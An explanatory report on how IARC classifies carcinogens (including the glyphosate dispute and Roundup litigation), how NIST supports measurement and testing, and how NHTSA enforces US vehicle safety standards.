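The European Commission can act on EFSA's opinions, but no regulator has that role for IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency in Lyon. Governments don't have to act on IARC's classifications unless their own laws require it. Even so, one classification led California to add a common weedkiller to its official list of carcinogens and prompted lawsuits by more than 100,000 people.

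### How IARC reaches a classification

IARC evaluates "agents", which can be chemicals, viruses, foods or occupations such as painting. About every five years, an outside advisory group recommends agents to study, drawing on nominations from scientists, governments and the public. Under the current preamble to its monographs (IARC, 2019), IARC then chooses from these recommendations, considering how much research exists and how pressing the health question is.

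A working group of outside scientists reviews the evidence. IARC picks members for their expertise and excludes people with conflicts of interest. Experts with conflicts can attend as invited specialists if their knowledge is critical, but they cannot draft text about the cancer data or take part in the classification. The members write drafts in advance, then meet in Lyon for about eight days and try to reach a consensus, which need not be unanimous.

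The group generally considers only studies that anyone can read. Pesticide companies often hold unpublished studies, and the group can use these only if the companies make enough detail public for an independent check. It then grades three kinds of evidence:

- Human studies provide "sufficient" evidence if they link the agent to cancer and the group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding means that something else about the exposed people explains their cancers. If a causal link is credible but the group cannot rule out these other explanations, the evidence is "limited".
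- Animal studies usually provide sufficient evidence if the agent causes tumors in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.
- Mechanistic studies examine how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA. This evidence is "strong" if several kinds of experiment give consistent results.

The rules for combining the grades are fairly mechanical. The main ones are:

| Human evidence | Animal evidence | Mechanistic evidence | Classification |
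|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any | Any | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any, unless strong in exposed people | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | Group 2A |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in human cells or tissues | Group 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Limited or inadequate | Group 2B |

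Strong mechanistic evidence in exposed people, combined with sufficient animal evidence, can also put an agent in Group 1. Most agents that meet none of the criteria go into Group 3, "not classifiable". This often means nobody knows whether they cause cancer, so it is not a finding of safety. The words "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning. Most of the judgment goes into grading the evidence, where two competent scientists can disagree about whether bias has been ruled out with "reasonable confidence".

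### Processed meat and tobacco in the same group

In October 2015 a working group of 22 experts put processed meat, such as bacon and ham, in Group 1 because it causes colorectal cancer. Tobacco smoking is also in Group 1. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of the consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015) explains that the groups describe the strength of the evidence and not the size of the risk, so being in the same group does not make the two equally dangerous.

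Processed meat and smoking raise cancer risk by very different amounts. Eating 50 grams of processed meat every day, about one hot dog, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 percent, which would take an average person's lifetime risk from about 5 percent to 6 percent. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about 20-fold, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*. Researchers attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat, and about 1 million to tobacco.

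IARC has a reason to classify small risks. In a video from IARC (2015), the head of the monographs program said the risk from meat was small but still mattered for public health because so many people eat it. However, a government that banned everything in Group 1 would treat bacon the same way as cigarettes. It needs a risk assessment to choose a sensible response, and IARC leaves that assessment to others.

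### The glyphosate dispute

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto introduced in 1974. In March 2015 an IARC working group of 17 experts put glyphosate in Group 2A. They found limited evidence that it caused non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a blood cancer) in people, and sufficient evidence that it caused cancer in animals. Those two findings were enough for Group 2A, but the experts also found strong evidence that glyphosate could damage DNA and cause oxidative stress, a chemical process that can harm cells.

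The EU was already deciding whether to renew its approval of glyphosate. In November 2015 EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization found it unlikely to pose a cancer risk through food. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency, which classifies chemical hazards under EU law, decided that the evidence did not justify classifying it as a carcinogen. That December, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed classifying it as "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans". According to the law firm alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling*, regulators in Canada, Australia and Japan also disagreed with IARC.

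European governments still struggled to agree on renewing glyphosate's approval. In 2016 they failed to reach a qualified majority, and the Commission temporarily extended the approval. In November 2017, 18 of the 28 governments backed a five-year renewal, after Germany's agriculture minister voted yes over the objections of its environment minister. EFSA reviewed glyphosate again in 2023 and found no critical areas of concern, although it noted some gaps in the data. The governments failed twice more to reach a qualified majority, so the Commission renewed the approval itself, until December 2033.

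### Why did the experts disagree?

The distinction between hazard and risk, which people often use to explain the dispute, explains only part of it. IARC assesses hazard, whereas the joint WHO meeting considered whether residues in food were dangerous, which helps explain why their conclusions differed. But EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency also judged hazard, and they still disagreed with IARC.

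The EPA and IARC relied on different studies. The EPA told reporters that it had "considered a significantly more extensive and relevant dataset" than IARC, according to KBIA's *Supreme Court overturns $1.25 million Roundup lawsuit* (2026). It counted 15 acceptable animal cancer studies, while IARC considered eight. Much of the extra material came from companies, which must test a pesticide to get it approved but need not publish the results. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage that each body used. He found that the EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company studies, 99 percent of which were negative, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, about 70 percent of which were positive. Benbrook had testified for people suing Monsanto, but his comparison shows how much the choice of studies mattered. Neither choice is neutral, because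 companies want negative results and journals may prefer positive ones.

EFSA and IARC also examined different substances. Farmers spray a product that contains glyphosate and other ingredients, including surfactants that help it stick to and enter leaves. EFSA assessed mainly pure glyphosate, because EU law leaves the finished products to national authorities. IARC considered studies of both the pure chemical and the products. If a surfactant damaged DNA, IARC could find a danger in the product even though EFSA was right about pure glyphosate.

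Even when the experts looked at the same animal study, they sometimes disagreed about the statistics. In a 1983 study for Monsanto, male mice ate food containing different amounts of glyphosate, and pathologists later counted kidney tumors:

| Group | Mice examined | Mice with kidney tumors |
|---|---|---|
| No glyphosate | 49 | 1 |
| Low dose | 49 | 0 |
| Middle dose | 50 | 1 |
| High dose | 50 | 3 |

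A pairwise test compares one treated group with the untreated mice. If glyphosate had no effect, a difference at least as large as 3 in 50 against 1 in 49 would arise by chance about 32 percent of the time, so the difference is weak evidence of an effect. A trend test checks whether tumors become more common as the dose rises across all four groups. Chance would produce a trend at least this strong only about 3.4 percent of the time, which is below the usual 5 percent threshold.

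IARC's experts gave weight to the trend. EFSA's experts relied more on pairwise comparisons and on tumor rates in untreated mice from earlier studies, and doubted the relevance of very high doses. The high-dose mice ate food that was 3 percent glyphosate. The experts also had to consider how many tests researchers had run. If analysts check 40 kinds of tumor that a chemical does not affect, they should expect about two to pass a 5 percent threshold by chance. But a group of 50 mice is too small to reliably detect a modest increase in a rare tumor, so a strict test will miss some real dangers.

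The result also depends heavily on a single mouse. A pathologist working for Monsanto found the tumor in the untreated group only when reexamining the slides. Without that tumor, the trend result would have a probability of about 0.8 percent instead of 3.4 percent. The experts therefore disagreed about a decision rule as well as about biology.

### What studies of farmers found

The largest study of glyphosate and cancer in people is the Agricultural Health Study, which US government researchers run in Iowa and North Carolina. In the 1990s they asked farmers and other pesticide users about their work, then tracked who got cancer. In 2018 Gabriella Andreotti and her colleagues reported results for 54,251 people, about 83 percent of whom had used glyphosate. The heaviest users developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma at 0.87 times the rate of people who had never used it (95 percent confidence interval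 0.64 to 1.20). This suggests no increase, though the data cannot exclude a small one. The heaviest users also developed acute myeloid leukemia at 2.44 times the rate of people who had never used glyphosate, but the interval was 0.94 to 6.32, so the difference could be due to chance.

A year later, Luoping Zhang and four co-authors combined these results with five case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with and without cancer about their past exposure. Where they could, they used the most heavily exposed group from each study. They estimated that heavy exposure raised the risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma by 41 percent (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 75 percent). An increase of that size would raise an American's lifetime risk from about 2 percent to nearly 3 percent.

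Both results have weaknesses. People with cancer may search their memories harder for a cause, which would make a harmless chemical look dangerous in a case-control study. The Agricultural Health Study avoided that problem because it recorded exposure before people became ill. But more than a third of its participants did not answer the follow-up survey, so the researchers had to estimate their later use. Errors in such estimates often hide a real effect. The evidence makes a large danger unlikely, but it does not settle whether years of heavy use slightly raise the risk of lymphoma.

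### Charges of bias

Each side accused the other of letting outside interests influence the science. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's working group, knew of newer data from the Agricultural Health Study that showed no link with lymphoma. Reuters reported in 2017 that he had testified that these data would have made a Group 2A classification less likely. The group could not use them because they were unpublished. Critics also attacked Christopher Portier, who signed a consulting contract soon after the classification appeared with lawyers suing over Roundup. Portier denied that money had influenced him, and as an invited specialist at the meeting he had no part in the final classification.

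Critics accused the regulators of being too close to industry. Germany's risk assessment institute prepared the first draft of the EU assessment. In 2019 a study for members of the European Parliament found that about half the text in the draft's chapters on published health studies came from the companies' application without proper attribution. The institute replied that it had checked the companies' summaries and kept those it agreed with. The chairman of the joint WHO meeting also held a post at a research institute that had received money from Monsanto.

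In the best-documented case, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review article in 2000 concluding that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In an email that became public in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed that the company write another paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak", and said it had handled the 2000 review this way. Scientists kept citing the review anyway. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the journal retracted the article in November 2025, after the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes complained. The editor objected to the hidden authorship and to the article's reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies when other studies existed. According to the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026), the retraction notice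 also raised possible undisclosed payments to the authors. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says the article properly acknowledged Monsanto's role.

In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) call for the journal to reverse the retraction. The ghostwriting is a good reason to distrust the review, but it does not show that glyphosate causes cancer. Regulators also have the underlying studies and later evidence.

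New animal data have kept the dispute going. In June 2025 a team led by the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian cancer laboratory, published a two-year study of rats exposed from before birth to pure glyphosate or one of two commercial products containing it. The lowest of the three doses was the EU's acceptable daily intake for people, adjusted for body weight. The team reported more leukemia and several other kinds of tumor in treated rats, including those given pure glyphosate. About 40 percent of the leukemia deaths among treated rats occurred in the first year of life, which is unusually early. But many of the increases involved only a few animals, and reviewers of the institute's past studies had questioned how it diagnosed leukemia and lymphoma. Another laboratory would need to repeat the result to make it convincing.

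### How California gave IARC's finding legal force

In 1986 California voters passed Proposition 65, which requires the state to list chemicals known to cause cancer. The law refers to substances that IARC identifies as human or animal carcinogens, so a Group 2A classification generally leads to a listing without state officials reassessing the science. California listed glyphosate in July 2017, although the state's own toxicologists had concluded ten years earlier that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard.

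Monsanto sued, arguing that California had given lawmaking power to a foreign body that did not answer to the state's voters. The state courts disagreed because those voters had chosen to rely on IARC.

A listing normally obliges businesses to warn people before exposing them to the chemical, unless the exposure is low enough. California set the threshold for glyphosate at 1,100 micrograms a day. Proposition 65 therefore adds a rough risk assessment to IARC's hazard finding. Farm groups challenged the glyphosate warning requirement, and a federal judge blocked it. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld that decision, ruling that California could not force companies to give a cancer warning that most regulators disputed, though glyphosate stayed on the list.

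### Juries and settlements

IARC's classification had a larger effect in the courts. Reason's *Supreme Court Quashes Scientifically Bogus Lawsuits Against Roundup Herbicide* (2026), an opinion article that supports Monsanto's position, traces the thousands of Roundup lawsuits to the 2015 monograph. Plaintiffs could cite the monograph as support from a respected scientific body, and Monsanto's emails as evidence that the company had tried to shape the science.

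In August 2018 a San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to Dewayne Johnson, a school groundskeeper with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Courts later cut the award to about $20.5 million. In 2019 another California jury awarded a couple more than $2 billion, which a judge reduced to about $87 million. Bayer has won many other trials. The jurors had to decide whether Roundup had caused a particular person's cancer, a question that IARC had not tried to answer.

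In 2020 Bayer agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion, mostly to settle existing claims. It also removed glyphosate from the version of Roundup it sells to American consumers. In February 2026 it proposed another settlement, worth $7.25 billion, to cover tens of thousands of current and future claims, according to The Spokesman-Review's *US Supreme Court scales back Roundup cancer suits in win for Bayer*. Bayer took these steps while almost every regulator that had examined glyphosate still allowed it.

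### The Supreme Court sides with the EPA

John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, saying that two decades of using Roundup had given him non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the company had not warned him of the danger, and a state appeals court upheld the award in 2025.

Under federal law, a company cannot sell a pesticide until the EPA registers it. As The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains, the agency must first determine that the product works and is not unreasonably harmful when people use it properly. It must also approve the label. States may not impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

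On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell* that this barred Durnell's claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Monsanto had to use the label the EPA had approved, which had no cancer warning, until the agency allowed or required a change. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Court compared the EPA's decision to the FDA's premarket approval of medical devices, which also overrides some state claims. Monsanto's lawyer had argued at the hearing, "You shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess that judgment." KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that the Trump administration supported the company. The Biden administration had taken the opposite view in an earlier Roundup case.

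In a dissent joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that federal law also forbids selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning, even after the EPA has approved it. On her reading, Missouri was enforcing a duty that federal law already imposed. Her argument has practical force because lawsuits can uncover evidence that a regulator never saw, which is how the Monsanto emails came to light. The majority answered that people with new evidence can petition the EPA to change or cancel a registration, as Coastal Review's *Supreme Court sides with herbicide maker in lymphoma case* (2026) reports. But a petitioner cannot demand a company's internal documents as a plaintiff can.

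The decision probably ends most claims that Roundup's label should have carried a cancer warning, but it does not cover every kind of lawsuit. A company's defense in other pesticide cases may depend on how closely the EPA examined the danger in question, according to Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims Challenging EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels*.

The EPA's own finding on glyphosate is also unsettled. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the health part of the agency's latest review, ruling that the evidence did not support the agency's conclusion on cancer and that the agency had not followed its own guidelines. The existing registrations stayed in force. In December 2025 an EPA spokesman told The New Lede that a new assessment should be ready for public comment in 2026 and would not rely on the retracted review (*Citing “serious ethical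 concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). If the agency changes its conclusion on cancer, it can require the warning that Durnell's jury thought Monsanto should have given.

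## What does a measurement institute such as NIST decide?

IARC can't regulate, but its experts decide whether the evidence shows that an agent causes cancer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory within the US Commerce Department, mostly gives others the means to reach their own findings. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, when Americans were using as many as eight different definitions of the gallon.

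NIST maintains the national standards for units such as the kilogram and the volt, and calibrates instruments for companies and other laboratories. It also develops test methods and sells reference materials, which are samples whose contents it has carefully measured. For example, a food laboratory can analyze a jar of NIST's peanut butter to check whether its instruments measure fat and protein correctly. NIST also houses the government's center for testing frontier AI models.

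### From a shop scale to the kilogram

*Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) is a guide to judging products from uncertain measurements. A joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies wrote it as JCGM 106, and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) republished it. One of its examples is a grocery scale that must show between 999.5 and 1,000.5 grams when it weighs a standard one-kilogram weight.

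An inspector who checks a scale this way has to trust the weight. In the United States, a state laboratory typically compares the inspector's weight with a more accurate one of its own, which it can trace to NIST's standards. NIST ties those standards to the kilogram, which governments redefined in 2019 using the Planck constant, a fixed number from quantum physics.

This chain makes the scale's reading traceable. NIST defines traceability as a link to a reference through a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which contributes to the uncertainty. Because errors add up, weights closer to NIST in the chain must be more accurate. An inspector's one-kilogram weight may be off by about 100 milligrams, a fifth of the error allowed in the scale. A one-kilogram weight in the best international class may be off by only 0.5 milligrams.

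Sending an instrument to NIST once isn't enough to make its later readings traceable, because NIST also expects dated records of every link in the calibration chain and a statement of uncertainty for each measurement. A weight dropped a week after calibration may no longer match its certificate, so owners need to have their standards recalibrated from time to time. According to NIST's *GMP 13 Ensuring Traceability* (2019), nobody should accept a NIST test number as proof that another organization's measurement is traceable.

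### Who can take the scale out of use?

If the scale shows 1,003 grams, NIST can't do anything about it. In a presentation on its role, NIST said it has no "police power or authority over the States" and estimated that 605 states, territories, counties and cities oversee weights and measures. Their inspectors can reject a scale and order the shop to stop using it.

NIST does influence the rules that inspectors apply. It publishes Handbook 44, which sets the permitted errors for scales, fuel pumps and other commercial devices. State and local officials amend the handbook through the National Council on Weights and Measures, with technical advice from NIST (2026). All 50 states adopt the handbook, according to NIST, but it has legal force only because they do. Under some versions of the model state law, the state's director of weights and measures must adopt each new edition.

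### A reading close to the limit

Suppose a factory's waste water may contain no more than 10.0 nanograms of mercury per liter, and a laboratory measures 9.8. The true value could still be above the limit, because no instrument is perfect and repeated readings vary. The laboratory expresses this doubt as a standard uncertainty, here 0.2. If the possible true values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around the reading, and the laboratory has no other information about the water, then:

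chance that the true value exceeds the limit = 1 − Φ((limit − reading) / standard uncertainty)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its center. Here z is (10.0 − 9.8) / 0.2, or 1, so the chance that the sample is over the limit is about 16 percent. A regulator who finds that too high could accept only readings up to 9.6. A sample that just passes would then have about a 2 percent chance of being over the limit. Measurement specialists call the gap between 9.6 and 10.0 a guard band.

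A regulator could also put the guard band on the other side of the limit, and fail a sample only if the reading is above 10.4. The same readings give different results under each rule:

| Reading | Chance the true value exceeds 10.0 | Accept up to 9.6 | Accept up to 10.0 | Accept up to 10.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | 2% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 9.8 | 16% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 10.0 | 50% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
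| 10.2 | 84% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 10.6 | 99.9% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The strict rule protects people downstream, but it makes the factory more likely to fail when its water is legal. Water that really contains 9.7 nanograms is legal, but it would fail the 9.6 cutoff about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for a cutoff of 10.0. OIML calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms. A cutoff at the limit itself, like the one in the CPSC's helmet rule, splits the risk between them.

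Police often use the lenient rule, because they want to be sure a driver was speeding before writing a ticket. In an example from OIML, the speed limit is 100 kilometers per hour and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2 percent. To be 99.9 percent sure, the police should ticket only drivers measured at about 107 or more.

Metrologists can calculate both risks for any cutoff, but not how much of each is acceptable. OIML describes setting the limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of a mistake. A regulator, a standards committee or the parties to a contract normally make these decisions. A better instrument can reduce the conflict between the two risks. If the laboratory cut its uncertainty to 0.1, the regulator could accept readings up to 9.8 and still keep the consumer's risk at about 2 percent.

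### Face recognition

NIST tests face recognition software but does not approve or reject it. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST runs it on large collections of photographs that it does not release to them. NIST counts false positives, in which the software matches photos of two different people, and false negatives, in which it fails to match two photos of the same person. Users choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, so they can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

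In December 2019 NIST researchers Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka reported tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photos of more than 8 million people. When comparing one photo with another, as a passport gate does, many algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. But some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, and some of the most accurate algorithms for searching a database showed almost no difference between groups.

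Members of Congress who proposed halting federal use of face recognition in 2020 cited the 100-fold difference that the report found in the worst products. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposed such bans, cited the best algorithms as evidence that the technology could be fair. Both sides had read the data correctly, but for a police department choosing software, the result for the particular algorithm matters much more than either claim.

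Companies advertise their NIST results, and government buyers consult them. In 2022 Virginia's legislators wrote the tests into law and chose the passing threshold themselves. The state's police may use only software that has achieved at least 98 percent true positives in a NIST evaluation, with minimal differences between demographic groups.

The 98 percent figure places no limit on false positives. A developer can find more true matches by accepting weaker resemblances, but the software will then also match more innocent people to photos of suspects.

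### Building failures

After the World Trade Center collapsed in 2001, Congress authorized NIST to investigate major building failures. Its teams can enter a site and subpoena evidence, but they can only recommend changes to building codes and practices. Federal law bars the use of the teams' reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

In 2005 NIST made 30 recommendations based on its study of the twin towers. The International Code Council, a private organization that writes model building codes, acted on some of them. For example, it called for an additional stairway in many new buildings over 420 feet (128 meters) tall. Builders had to follow that rule only where a state or city adopted it.

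Lawmakers can also act before NIST has finished. A condominium tower in Surfside, Florida, collapsed in June 2021 and killed 98 people. In May 2022, while NIST was still investigating the cause, Florida passed a law requiring inspections of older condominium buildings. That was reasonable, since owners of aging buildings could look for serious damage without knowing exactly what had gone wrong in Surfside.

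### Encryption for the government

NIST has much more power over encryption products. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data in a device such as a phone or server. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST regards unvalidated encryption as "providing no protection", according to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*.

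A module's maker hires an accredited laboratory to test it against a federal standard, currently FIPS 140-3. If the module passes, the laboratory sends its evidence to the government and recommends validation. Program reviewers examine the evidence, question the laboratory and decide whether to issue a certificate. For a company that depends on federal sales, the certificate works much like a license. A company without a certificate can still sell to private customers, although NIST's *Executive Summary* notes that many companies and foreign governments also require one.

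Like licensing, validation also causes delays. *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, by Corsec, a consultancy that helps companies through the process, put the government's part of a FIPS 140-3 validation at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024. NIST attributes the delays to limited staff, incomplete submissions and unclear documentation. Some software makers release new versions every few weeks or months, so the newest version of a product may not yet have a certificate when a federal buyer needs it.

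In 2024 the program began offering interim certificates after a lighter review. According to *Final call to submit for interim validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, these gave less assurance and lasted two years instead of the usual five. NIST at least told buyers which modules it had checked less thoroughly, whereas an agency that approves a product after a rushed review normally gives it the same approval as any other.

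The wait for a reviewer has since become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for November 26, 2026, had 181 modules and named 173 of them. Only 13 of the named modules were waiting for review, nine of them since late October or November. An Amazon Web Services module, tracked from May 2025 in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, had waited about 329 days for a review that then took 25 days.

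Companies can still spend months answering questions. SafeLogic, which makes encryption software, submitted a module on May 19, 2026. Archer (2026) predicted in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* that the module would be validated before the end of the year, but in late November it was still at the comment stage. NIST is now adding software that checks a submission for gaps before a person reviews it.

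### What makes a measurement trustworthy?

OIML's method applies only to a single quantity, defined precisely enough to have "an essentially unique true value". Mass meets that condition easily. Some other quantities are defined by the test used to measure them. Engineers find a metal's Rockwell hardness by pressing a hard point or ball into it with a set force and measuring how deep it goes. Changing the force or the shape of the point changes the result, so a hardness figure means little unless everyone follows the same procedure.

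A measurement also needs a stable reference. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Over about a century, the masses of the cylinder and some of its official copies diverged by about 50 micrograms. Nobody could tell whether the copies had gained mass or the original had lost it, because the original weighed one kilogram by definition. NIST keeps its face recognition test photos from developers for a related reason. If developers could train their software on those photos, its scores would rise even if it became no better at recognizing anyone else.

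Finally, other laboratories must be able to get the same result, within the stated uncertainty. National institutes check this for mass by measuring the same weights in turn and comparing their answers. Outsiders can't repeat NIST's face recognition tests exactly because the photos are private, but they can test the same software on other faces. Findings about a building collapse are harder to check because nobody can repeat the collapse. NIST used computer simulations to explain how fire brought down 7 World Trade Center, a 47-story building near the twin towers, and other engineers can challenge the assumptions in those simulations.

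Parts of a cryptographic test are easier to reproduce than almost any physical measurement. A laboratory gives an encryption algorithm a known input and checks whether the output matches the correct answer. But reviewers also have to judge whether the company's documents and the laboratory's evidence are good enough, and two competent reviewers may disagree.

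## How are cars kept safe in the US without approval before sale?

Carmakers certify their own products and can start selling a new model without showing NHTSA any test results. By contrast, a company can't sell encryption products to federal agencies until NIST's program has certified them.

Congress set up this system in 1966 through the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which both houses approved unanimously (Canis, 2021, *Motor Vehicle Safety*). Until then, states had regulated cars lightly, often by copying the recommendations of a professional association, the Society of Automotive Engineers. Road deaths were rising, and in 1965 Ralph Nader had argued in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that cars were needlessly dangerous.

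### Standards that any laboratory can check

The act requires NHTSA's safety standards to be practicable, meet a safety need and use objective terms. More than 60 are now in force. One sets limits for a head-on crash into a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour. For example, the crash may not compress the chest of a belted dummy the size of an average man by more than 63 millimeters.

A standard is objective if different laboratories can test the same car and get the same result without relying on anyone's opinion. Courts have ruled against NHTSA when it did not specify a test clearly enough. In 1972 a federal appeals court blocked part of an early rule on airbags and similar devices because NHTSA had not described the crash dummy precisely enough. In 1998 another court refused to enforce a recall of about 91,000 Chrysler cars that had failed a seat belt test. It ruled that NHTSA had not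 given the company fair notice of how the laboratory would position the test equipment.

NHTSA must follow its published procedures when it tests cars, but manufacturers can use other evidence. NHTSA (2020) said in a legal notice that a company may rely on computer simulations or engineering analysis, as long as it takes "reasonable care" to make sure the car would pass the official test. The company then puts a label on the car certifying that it complies. If the car later fails a test by NHTSA, the company must recall and fix it even if it took reasonable care, although that care can protect it from a fine.

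A sensible manufacturer therefore aims to beat the limit by a comfortable margin. This margin works like a guard band in measurement, except that the company chooses how wide to make it.

### How NHTSA checks

NHTSA buys new cars from dealers, so the manufacturer can't prepare a special one for the test. Independent laboratories test the cars under contract. If a car fails, the manufacturer can examine it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff. Most companies then recall the model. If a company refuses, the agency must hold a public hearing before making a final decision, and the company can challenge a recall order in court.

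NHTSA ran 118 compliance tests on vehicles and 373 on equipment such as tires and child seats from April 2024 through March 2025, according to its *Office of Vehicle Safety Compliance Quarterly Metrics*. Hundreds of vehicle models are sold in the US, and each must meet dozens of standards, so NHTSA never checks most combinations of model and standard. Even so, in its *FY 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025), the agency credited the tests with recalls of more than 3.5 million vehicles and pieces of equipment since 2022.

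A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, for example if a part wears out too soon. NHTSA looks for such defects in crash data, reports from manufacturers and about 80,000 consumer complaints a year. It opened 98 defect investigations in 2023 and 2024. A company that finds a safety defect itself must tell the agency within five working days and repair the cars for free.

NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) counts 891 vehicle recalls in 2025, covering 29.3 million vehicles:

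| Recalls in 2025 | Number | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| For safety defects | 649 | 21.8 million |
| For failing a federal standard | 242 | 7.5 million |
| Of all these, influenced by NHTSA | 102 | 14.8 million |

Companies started most recalls without pressure from the agency, but the recalls the agency influenced covered about half of all recalled vehicles. Many owners never get the repair. For recalls that began in 2024, the average completion rate was about 73 percent.

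NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,168 for each violation, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026), and each car can count as a separate violation. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million, partly because it was too slow to recall cars with faulty rearview cameras.

NHTSA is often slow to investigate defects. The inspector general of its parent, the Department of Transportation (DOT), sampled 27 defect investigations and found that 26 had missed the agency's own time targets, as Insurance Journal (2023) reported. NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* shows its staff falling from the equivalent of 782 full-time employees in fiscal year 2025 to 590 in 2026, with 544 requested for 2027. With fewer investigators, NHTSA will probably take longer to finish investigations, while people keep driving the cars being investigated.

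### The GM ignition switch

In the early 2000s General Motors fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump in the road could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This shut off the engine and power steering and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash.

GM engineers knew before the Cobalt went on sale that the switch could shut off the engine, but the company treated this as an inconvenience. In 2005 it told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. The next year an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, which made the problem harder to trace.

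NHTSA also had clues. In 2007 an agency official proposed investigating why airbags in these cars had not inflated, but a review panel saw no clear trend. That year a Wisconsin state trooper had suggested in a crash report that the ignition switch might be responsible. NHTSA looked at the airbags again in 2010 and still did not open an investigation.

The explanation came out through a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a Georgia nurse who died in her Cobalt in 2010. An engineer working for her family's lawyer took apart the switch from her car, compared it with a newer one and found that GM had changed the part. In 2014 GM recalled about 2.6 million cars, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths. NHTSA fined the company $35 million, then the legal maximum. Congress tripled the cap in 2015, and it has since risen with inflation.

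The DOT inspector general later blamed NHTSA's weak data analysis and poorly trained staff, among other problems, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015). No federal standard specified how hard an ignition switch should be to turn, so more compliance tests would not have helped.

Takata's airbags took years to recall as well. Their inflators could explode and spray metal fragments into the car. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. The recall covered more than 63 million airbags in the United States. In January 2021, according to Canis, nearly 16 million had not been replaced.

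### Crash ratings

Cars have still become much safer since 1966. NHTSA researchers estimated that technologies associated with the federal standards saved about 613,500 lives from 1960 through 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But carmakers had installed some of these technologies before the government required them. State laws also helped. The number of lives saved by seat belts rose from about 800 a year to about 6,000 after many states let police ticket people who did not wear them.

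Public crash ratings also influence car safety. NHTSA buys popular new models, tests them and gives them up to five stars. Dealers must show the ratings on the window sticker, but a car with a poor rating can stay on sale if it meets the federal standards. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurance companies fund, runs its own tests and rates cars from "poor" to "good", but it has no legal power over carmakers.

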